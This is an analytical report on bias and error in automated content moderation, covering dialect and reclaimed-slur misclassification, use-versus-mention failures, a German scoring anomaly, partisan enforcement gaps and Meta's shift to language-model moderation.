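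The obvious alternative explanation is vocabulary. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use casually, appeared in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. This classifier flagged practically every tweet with either word, whoever wrote it. That allows a rough estimate of how much the two words explain. The classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points, and the two words account for about

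$$(2.25-0.15)+(1.7-0.5)=3.3$$

of those points, or a quarter. The rest comes from other features of the tweets. Some of it may be more swearing and some may be harmless features of the dialect, and Davidson and colleagues did not examine which.

### Is a dialect a race?

Many Black Americans do not write in African American English, and some people who are not Black do. Using a dialect model also risks circularity, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The model works from words, so if annotators mark some of the words it associates with Black neighbourhoods as abusive, it will tend to select tweets that classifiers flag.

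Self-reported race avoids both problems. Sap and colleagues used 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, 374 of whom were Black and 3,184 white. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave tweets by Black users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users, a ratio of 1.5. When groups were defined by inferred dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1. The gap between Black and white users therefore remains when race is self-reported, but it is smaller than the dialect figures suggest.

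It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is *error*, because the tweets with self-reported race have no labels for abuse. Sap and colleagues only assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, though that seems a reasonable default.

These results are also old. By 2020, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov had already substantially cut false positives on the dialect by training a classifier to ignore signs of it (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*). The 46.3% is not an estimate for any system that a platform runs today.

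### People who describe racism

People can be flagged for describing racism they have experienced, even when they write in standard English. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) collects reports that Facebook and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor removed Black users' accounts of racism, sometimes through automated filters and sometimes through moderators. Some users were locked out for hours or days.

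Individual cases are often ambiguous. BuzzFeed News reported that Nextdoor suspended Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, for 48 hours after she criticised "racists on Nextdoor". But her post also taunted her neighbours, and a civility rule could prohibit taunts on any subject.

Stronger evidence comes from a study of real posts on a neighbourhood-based platform. Researchers compared posts in which people described being targets of racism with posts about negative experiences unrelated to race. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models, disproportionately flagged the posts about racism. Human users did the same, so a platform would not avoid the problem by relying on user reports.

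An invented example about migration shows why: "A man at the bus stop told me to go back to my own country." The words after "told me" are nearly what a hostile stranger would say. A classifier that gives those words a high score will also give the victim's account a high score, unless it gives enough weight to "told me". A migrant who wants to describe abuse in any detail can hardly avoid repeating it.

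### Quoting a claim to reject it

Philosophers distinguish between *using* words and *mentioning* them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who writes "The claim that Jews are born greedy goes back to medieval stereotypes" mentions it. Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate speech, often depends on mentioning the words it opposes.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts. A system should flag the statement but not the reply.

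| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The newer models made fewer errors of both kinds, so they were not just more lenient, but they still had trouble distinguishing use from mention. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified this way, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly.

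GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that did not, even though quotation marks signal that the words are someone else's. The published percentages and test statistics are consistent only with seven replies with quotation marks and 83 without, so the 28.6% represents two replies. The same pattern appeared for misinformation, where GPT-4's rates were 25% and 9.8%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the severity may cause the errors, rather than the quotation marks.

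Error rates also varied with the group that the hateful statement attacked. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jews, 4.8% of replies to hatred of Muslims and 0.8% of replies to hatred of migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 0.4% of replies to hatred of migrants.

That is only partly reassuring for people who answer anti-migrant posts, because experts wrote these replies, mostly calmly and with facts. A reply can repeat the common claim that migrants take jobs without using any language that would look hateful out of context. An angry reply that throws a slur back at the person who used it does contain such language, and it's probably closer to what people post.

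Instructions can reduce the error. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. It then wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies instead of 8.9%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The researchers warn that people could exploit such an exemption by disguising abuse as a quotation or a rebuttal, but they did not test this.

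### Slurs that a group has taken back

The surrounding words usually show whether a post is quoting an insult. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use among themselves, are harder to judge. Their meaning depends on who is speaking, so the text alone may not show whether they are meant as insults.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur (the "f-word") and the "b-word". At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and by majority vote they labeled about 59% of the posts reclaimed and the rest derogatory. The audit covered four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective.

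Chance and Chang use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between each system and the community majority. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Accuracy alone would be misleading on this dataset because a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the f-word, it was positive for some model families and negative for others. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04, from Llama 3. The n-word scores suggest that the systems have almost no ability to tell the two uses apart. They are not evidence that the systems do worse than chance, because with only 100 posts per slur, kappa has a margin of error of very roughly 0.2 either way.

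WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 37%. This is a partly unfair measure of its performance, because its developers built it mainly to spot harmful requests to chatbots, and the audit counted a "harmful request" flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. OpenAI's endpoint often gave reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, but it gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores close to zero.

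Chance and Chang then added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. With these definitions, Gemma 2 changed more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong for all three slurs, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally did the opposite. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were left out of this test because the audit had no way to give them new definitions.

ShieldGemma's improvement shows how a better score can mislead. The researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal (0.13 and 0.15). The model had mostly become more lenient, and this dataset rewards leniency. A system that called every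 post reclaimed would have an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times 0.59\times 1}{0.59+1}\approx 0.74$$

which beats ShieldGemma even after the change.

The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt for the general models left this out. The longer prompt included it along with the definitions, so any gain from that prompt may come from the information about the author and not from the definitions. A platform often doesn't know who the author is either. If it assumes that every author is an insider, it will excuse outsiders who use the word as an insult.

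None of the three slurs is specific to migrants, and the sample is small and entirely in English. The general models are also well behind the newest ones. I would not put much weight on the ranking of systems, but the difficulty would remain even if the ranking changed, because no model can infer an author's identity from a text that doesn't reveal it.

### The same tweet in another language

People who write in different languages may also face different standards from the same service. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

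To check whether German speakers are ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Translation can soften an insult, but scores for Italian tweets barely changed after the same process, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers also found higher scores for German in Wikipedia summaries, which are rarely rude.

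The typical German tweet scored 0.085 points higher than its translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Lee, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from one of the institutes involved, gives this as "8.5% higher", which understates the difference.) Most tweets would still score far below any usual threshold, but the difference matters for those already near one. Nogara and colleagues estimate that a site would moderate about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

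The cause of the jump in scores for German is unknown. Ten exact scores made up more than 10% of results for tweets from the German-speaking countries, which looks more like a technical fault than a learned prejudice. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ö" nor particular words, including the German article "die", explained the jump. According to Lee, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese texts did not show the same jump, so the German result does not show how Perspective scores refugees who write in Arabic.

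The fault could also distort research on hostility to migrants, because researchers have used Perspective to compare countries. Nogara and colleagues cite work by Czymara and colleagues on YouTube comments after Islamist attacks, which counted a comment as an ethnic insult if its identity-attack score was above 0.9. By that measure, 5.4% of the German comments and 2.7% of the French comments were ethnic insults. Nogara and colleagues tested the toxicity score, not the identity-attack score, so it is uncertain whether ethnic insults were really twice as common in the German comments.

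## Do moderation systems treat the political left and right differently?

After the 2020 US election, Twitter suspended supporters of Donald Trump far more often than supporters of Joe Biden, but studies of real platforms have not shown that the right was punished more harshly for the same conduct. Controlled experiments show that a language model can judge identical text differently when someone adds a party name or a political persona. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged right-leaning election posts on immigration about twice as often as left-leaning ones, but the researchers did not check which posts deserved to be flagged.

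### What an unequal count can mean

Suppose a platform removes 4.2% of right-leaning posts and 2.6% of left-leaning ones. One possible explanation is that the system is biased, removing permitted posts from the right and leaving up equally permitted posts from the left. Another is that the rule restricts views held mostly by one side. A ban on "deportation rhetoric" falls mostly on the right, and a ban on insulting the police would probably fall mostly on the left, even if the platform enforces both perfectly. Or the rule and the system may both be neutral, and people on the right may break the rule more often.

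Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, use two formal criteria for bias, independence and separation. In their usual definitions, a system satisfies independence if it is equally likely to remove a post from either side:

$$P(\text{removed}\mid\text{left})=P(\text{removed}\mid\text{right})$$

It satisfies separation if the two sides have equal chances of removal among posts that break the rule, and also among posts that don't. With $v$ for whether a post breaks the rule, this means that for both values of $v$

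$$P(\text{removed}\mid\text{left},v)=P(\text{removed}\mid\text{right},v)$$

The platform above could satisfy separation. If its system catches 80% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly removes 1% of the others, on both sides, it will remove 2.6% of left-leaning posts when 2% of them break the rule, and 4.2% of right-leaning posts when 4% of them do. It fails independence only because the two sides break the rule at different rates. To equalise the removal rates, it would have to miss more abuse on the right or wrongly remove more posts on the left. Whenever the two sides break the rule at different rates, a system that does better than chance cannot satisfy both criteria.

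Raw counts of removals test independence, meaning whether posts from the left and right are removed at the same rate. They are weak evidence of bias because one side may break the rules more often. Testing separation, meaning whether the system makes mistakes at the same rate for both sides, requires someone to decide which posts broke the rule, and critics can then accuse that person of bias. Researchers can reduce this problem by using raters from both parties.

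Separation also doesn't test whether the rule itself is fair. If a rule forbids calls for stricter borders, a perfectly accurate system satisfies separation while it removes one side of an argument. Reading the rule can reveal this problem, as can applying a different rule to the same posts and checking whether the gap shrinks. The clearest evidence about bias in the model itself comes from experiments like the counterfactual tests, which change only the political side.

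### Models that play a partisan

Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* describes automated moderation systems as "incapable of understanding political motivation or affiliation". This is a reasonable description of a classifier that reacts to swear words, but not of language models, which can adopt a political perspective well enough to change what they classify as hateful.

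In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. They had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 items and places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they kept the 400 personas with the most extreme results and had the model judge posts while playing them.

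One set of posts contained 688 Reddit comments attacking political groups, all labelled hateful in the original dataset. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals when it played left-wing personas and 51.0% when it played right-wing ones. The odds of a flag were 2.29 and 1.04 respectively, which gives an odds ratio of 2.2. A ratio above 1 means that left-wing personas flagged more than right-wing ones.

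| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The smallest model flagged more content with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones, regardless of the target, much as Democrats in surveys favour more removal than Republicans. The two larger models flagged more attacks on their persona's own side. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 75.9% of attacks on right-wingers with a right-wing persona and 63.1% with a left-wing one. Civelli and colleagues suspect that this tendency grows with model size, but the two Llamas were the only models of the same design they could compare.

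Every comment in the experiment was labeled hateful, so the results measure missed abuse and can't show whether a persona makes a model flag *permitted* criticism of the other side. The label is also debatable. On a site whose hate speech rule doesn't cover political ideology, the persona that flagged fewer of these comments would have followed the rule more closely.

A more ordinary test used 10,000 posts, some hateful and some not, with racial, religious and other groups as targets. Personas hardly changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, which was 78.0% without them and 78.3% with them. But the model flagged 36.7% of posts as a left-wing libertarian and 31.5% as a right-wing authoritarian. The published precision and recall imply the following error rates:

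| Persona | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing libertarian | 24% | 17% | 77.9% |
| Right-wing authoritarian | 20% | 26% | 78.9% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a difference of one percentage point and miss the change in the kind of error.

None of this shows which way a model leans by default. A model that can imitate a committed socialist on request may be neutral without a persona, and the researchers deliberately chose the most extreme personas. The table for political attacks compares left with right but omits the models without a persona, so the default could lie anywhere between the two or outside them. The result matters more for how people write instructions. A site that tells a model to act as a certain kind of moderator, perhaps to set a friendly tone, might unintentionally bias the model's judgements.

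### One immigration statement, four party names

Real posts often carry a political label without any persona, because the author's profile names a party or the text includes a slogan. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested how such labels affect judgments of statements about immigration. It repeated a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten people read 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos and classified each as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. Each statement came either without a party or with one of four parties named as the speaker. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might instead begin "We Greens stand for".

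Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all five versions of every statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They ran each version ten times and took the most common answer. The table shows how a party name changed the chance of each answer, in percentage points, compared with the version without a party.

| Party named | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
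| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Naming the centre-right People's Party also shifted answers towards "negative", but the effect was small and was statistically significant only when the researchers allowed for differences between statements. Among the human readers, only naming the Greens or the Freedom Party had any effect.

The figures in the table average over all the statements, including ones so clear that no party name could change the answer. The original experiment used a method that accounts for such differences between statements. With that method, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 45.6 points for the models and 22 points for people. Models seem to rely on the party name more than people do, but part of the gap may come from noise in the human answers. People also disagree for other reasons, which makes the effect of a party name harder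 to detect, while these models ran on a setting that made their answers as predictable as possible.

Using the party label is not clearly a mistake. "A modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and a reader who knows that the Freedom Party wrote it can fairly guess that it means less immigration. The task was to judge a statement's attitude to immigration, and the speaker's identity is evidence of that attitude. Most moderation rules instead concern whether a post attacks people, and under those rules a party name should make no difference to how a call for tighter border controls is judged. It is untested whether the models would also rate such a call as more *hateful* when it comes from the Freedom Party. There is some reason to worry, because agreement (alpha) between GPT-4o and the human readers was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the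 Freedom Party's. The model was therefore least reliable as a substitute for human readers on statements attributed to the far right.

A site could withhold the author's name and profile from the model. That would remove one source of bias, but it would also make reclaimed slurs harder to distinguish from insults. Cues in the post itself, such as a campaign hashtag, would remain.

### Toxicity scores during an election

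Two teams have scored posts on X, formerly Twitter, from around the 2024 US presidential election. Both used the same public collection, so their results are not fully independent.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, analyzed 726,566 original posts from the five weeks around election day. A language model classified each post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on its text. A post counted as toxic if OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged it for any category of harm, including hate, harassment and violence. The endpoint flagged 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones.

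The small overall gap hides large ones on particular issues:

| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% |
| Race and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% |

Immigration made up 4.3% of the collection, or about 31,000 posts. It has the widest gap of all ten issues, and it is tempting to read the numbers as proof either that the right is more hateful about immigrants or that OpenAI's endpoint is biased against the right. They fit both. Assume, purely for illustration, that the endpoint catches 80% of the posts that break a site's rule, and that it wrongly flags 10% of permitted left-leaning posts. Then about 12% of the left-leaning posts break the rule. The right-leaning total could come about in either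 of these ways:

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning, if the classifier is fair | Right-leaning, if it is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 12% | 38% | 12% |
| Of those, flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Permitted posts flagged | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| All posts flagged | about 18.5% | about 37% | about 37% |

To tell which column is closer to the truth, people would have to judge a sample of the posts against a written rule. The answer might fall between the columns, and it would depend partly on whether the rule allows calls for mass deportation.

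There are reasons to expect some of each. Right-leaning users may write more about borders, and the German TikTok study found that newer models wrongly flagged peaceful comments about border control. Violent crime had the highest flag rate of any issue on both sides, and Cao and colleagues warn that the endpoint may mistake descriptions of violence for hostility towards someone. A post about a crime by a migrant might therefore be flagged because of the crime. But harassment was the largest category in the flagged immigration posts, and hate was more prominent there than on most issues, so descriptions of crime are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

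The sorting into left and right may also exaggerate the differences. The model that sorted the posts saw only their text, and a calm post about visa numbers reveals little about its author's politics. Such posts tend to be labeled "neutral", which leaves the angrier ones in the partisan groups. If the model treated harsh wording about immigrants as a sign that a post was right-leaning, some of the gap on immigration comes from the sorting. The sample also excludes posts that X had already removed, and nobody outside the company knows how many it removed from each side.

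In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective to score 261,501 original posts and about 2.4 million direct replies for toxicity, and GPT-4o mini to judge party affiliation. Republican posts were slightly more toxic, with a median score of 0.144 against 0.129 for Democratic posts. But Democratic posts drew more toxic replies, with a median of 0.199 against 0.178.

With millions of posts, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also report Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random item from one group outscores a random item from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.014 for Republican and Democratic posts. Ignoring ties, this means a random Republican post outscores a random Democratic one 50.7% of the time. For replies to the two parties' posts, the figure is 51.9%. These numbers compare whole distributions,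 and most posts score far below any usual threshold, so there could still be a larger difference among the few posts that a site would flag.

Toxic replies came disproportionately from political opponents. Under Republican posts, a Democrat's reply scored higher for toxicity than a Republican's about 60% of the time, and under Democratic posts, a Republican's reply scored higher than a Democrat's 58% of the time. Republicans wrote many more replies to the other party, 756,671 compared with 205,607 by Democrats. A platform that hid every reply above a certain score would therefore probably hide more Republican replies to Democrats than Democratic replies to Republicans, even if members of both parties were equally rude in each reply to an opponent.

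That finding needs some caution, because the instructions to GPT-4o mini listed an angry tone towards Democrats as one sign that a replier is a Republican, and vice versa. This could lead the model to classify hostile replies as coming from the opposing party. Singh and colleagues assigned each person the party that most of their replies suggested, which would correct some errors for people who replied often but none for people who replied once.

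### Who Twitter suspended after the 2020 election

The most cited evidence of what a platform did, rather than what a classifier might do, is a study of Twitter published in *Nature* in October 2024. Mosleh (2024) describes it in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences in platform enforcement*. The five researchers identified 100,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half who had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

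The team looked at what these people had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake-news. By those ratings, people in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

To address the objection that "misinformation" is a vague label and that fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the group had 970 raters and that the gap persisted even when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The balanced group gave relatively high ratings to two conservative outlets, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, as well as to the *New York Times*.

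Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* also object that the list of fake-news sites might itself "skew conservative". Balanced raters can't fix that, because they only rate the sites on the list. If the list left out low-quality sites popular on the left, the Biden group would look better than it was. Similar patterns in seven other datasets, which cover 2016 to 2023 and include people in 16 countries, make it less likely that a skewed list fully explains the result.

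Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, do not use a list. In Community Notes, users of X propose corrections to posts, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. The imbalance was larger among the helpful notes, although the requirement for agreement should have reduced it if it came from Democrats targeting their opponents.

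Republicans did not outnumber Democrats on the site, according to a random sample of about 474,000 posts. But the sample counts posts, not views, so Republican posts may have attracted more notes because more people saw them. Reach does not as easily explain why proposed notes were also more likely to succeed on Republican posts (10.4%) than on Democratic posts (6.8%). This gap remained when the researchers accounted for the topic and the poster's number of followers.

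The evidence that Republicans shared more misleading material in these years is fairly strong, but the evidence that this explains the suspensions is weaker. Four times as many bad links would not necessarily lead to about four times as many suspensions, so the similarity between that ratio and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions does not show that one caused the other. A count of links and a probability of suspension are on different scales, and there is no reason to expect them to rise in proportion. It is also not known why Twitter suspended each account. Reason calls the difference in sharing "at least one plausible explanation". The nine months also included January 2021, when Twitter banned Trump and may have treated his supporters unusually.

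Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, writes that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension, which suggests that hashtags added little once other traits were included. But politics and link-sharing were so closely correlated here that a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. The researchers claim only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, and they accept that their data can't rule it out. David Rand, one of the five researchers, adds that the same argument would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation and had more accounts suspended.

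Timing may also make a misinformation rule affect one side more than the other. Right after an election, the losing side has more reason to share false claims of fraud, so a neutral rule against such claims will affect that side more. None of these results carries over directly to immigration, where enforcing a hate speech rule means judging insults and generalisations instead of the reliability of a news site.

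### YouTube comments

Two earlier studies dealt with comments, which are closer to the abusive language that classifiers score. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) analysed 84,068 YouTube comments and found that those under right-leaning videos were more likely to be moderated. Those videos also had more misinformation and more extreme partisanship, and their comments contained more hate speech. The researchers concluded that these differences, rather than political bias, explained the heavier moderation.

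Their 2020 study used the formal criteria described above. It found that, among comparable cases, comments under left-leaning and right-leaning videos were equally likely to be moderated, according to a summary in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021).

Adjusting for hate speech can hide the bias that a study is meant to detect. This will happen if the detection tool wrongly counts harsh but permitted remarks about immigration as hate, and such remarks are more common under right-leaning videos. Adjusting for misinformation or extremeness likewise assumes that a platform is right to moderate more where these are present, which many critics dispute. A video's politics is also a poor guide to any one commenter's views, since people go to the other side's videos to argue. The YouTube studies do establish that the raw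 gap, which looked like bias, came mostly from differences in the kind of discussion.

### Removals that users report

Haimson and colleagues surveyed 909 Americans, asking whether a social media site had taken down any of their content or accounts in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported this more often than others, in a statistical model that accounted for age, income, education and other traits. The sample included 155 conservatives, 250 Black people and at least 151 transgender people because the researchers recruited extra members of each group.

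The researchers then analysed detailed answers from 207 conservative, transgender and Black participants. Conservatives had mostly lost offensive or allegedly offensive posts, misinformation, posts about Covid, adult content and hate speech. Transgender participants often described losing posts about transgender or queer issues, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, and posts removed as "adult" although they followed the site's guidelines. Black participants often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers concluded that removals of conservatives' posts often followed the rules, while many of the other removals were mistakes or fell into a grey area.

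The equal treatment of complaints in the first survey and the unequal verdict in the second rest on different kinds of evidence. The researchers could not see the posts, so they based the verdict on people's own descriptions of whether a post had broken a rule. They state that they are all politically liberal and that they took a "social justice perspective". They tried to limit the effect by assessing the answers without regard to participants' politics, but a post about immigration or gender often reveals its author's politics. Using raters from both parties, as the Twitter study did, would have made the conclusion harder to dismiss.

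The first question also measures removal and disagreement together, because someone who accepts that a removed post broke the rules should answer "no". If conservatives object more to moderation in general, as surveys suggest, they will report more disputed removals even when platforms remove the same share of each group's posts. That could inflate the result for conservatives, but it doesn't show that the removals were right.

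These reports also do not isolate automated moderation, since a post can disappear in the same way whether a hostile volunteer in a Facebook group or a badly trained classifier removed it. Participants attributed 68% of removals to the platform itself and about 23% to a user with a moderator's role, and some did not know who had removed their content.

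## Has the move to large language models reduced wrongful blocking of political subjects?

Nobody has shown that the move to large language models has reduced wrongful blocking of political posts on large platforms. Meta reports that its language models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but it gives only an average across all its rules. Results from outside tests are mixed. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than half as many replies to hate speech as Perspective did. But a newer version of OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged more than seven times as many encyclopedia entries on social issues as an older one.

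### What closes with Perspective

Perspective stops working on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with moving to another service. A news site that holds comments above a certain Perspective score will have to choose a new system and a new threshold, because the old threshold doesn't apply to another model's scores.

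Researchers will also lose a measurement tool when Perspective closes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used Perspective to measure online discussion in 50 of them and to grade the output of language models in 61. Nobody will be able to rerun those measurements after the closure.

Some Perspective results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When one team rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A claim that a language model makes fewer errors than Perspective therefore depends on when researchers queried Perspective.

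Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. With these scores, developers can still compare a new system with Perspective on those snippets, but not on later text such as a slogan coined in 2027.

The instrument often performed poorly. On tweets from the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting what human coders judged uncivil was 0.33 out of 1. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long comment that turned abusive only after that point could pass.

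The language models replacing Perspective may share some of its faults. Google and DeepMind, among others, used Perspective to filter toxic text out of their language models' training data. Because Perspective over-flags African American English and posts about gay people, the filter removes too much of both, and the resulting models learn less about the language it misjudged. Hartmann and colleagues raise this reasonable concern in a position paper, but they did not measure how much it affects moderation.

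### What Meta reports

Meta has publicly gone furthest in adopting language models for moderation. In May 2025 it wrote that they were beginning to exceed human performance "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are based on large language models.

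Meta (2026) reports that in early tests the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also reports that they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the figures concerns hate speech or politics. Solicitation and scams are also easier to define than hostility to immigrants, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately the systems would judge a post on deportation.

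By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes these numbers to the *Financial Times*. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini, then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. Such a model can also learn the moderators' mistakes, much as older classifiers learned from their annotators.

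Meta's broadest error figure comes from a statement to the *Guardian*, reproduced in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta says that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. If both numbers hold for hate speech, that is an improvement on both measures. But the average covers every policy, and the statement doesn't separate wrong removals from other mistakes or explain who judged what counted as a mistake.

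A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If "13% fewer" means mistakes per decision, and the new system makes 20% more decisions than people did, the total number of mistakes changes by a factor of

$$1.20\times 0.87\approx 1.04$$

so it rises by 4%. The break-even point is about 15% more decisions. Meta promotes the new systems partly because they can handle more content and more languages, so growth on that scale is plausible.

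The 13% also comes from a comparison with human reviewers, not with the classifiers that Meta already ran. It therefore doesn't show whether the kind of immigration post that a classifier used to remove without human review is now more or less likely to stay up.

Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much worse account, describing tools that miss nuance, especially outside English, and "skeleton teams" that can no longer correct the errors. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs to a system may judge it harshly, but they also see mistakes that outsiders don't. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, or about 18 a month and then 110. This is weak evidence of wrongful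 blocking by language models because the half-year began before the March announcement, a monitor receives more reports as it becomes better known, and the summary does not say how many of the takedowns were errors.

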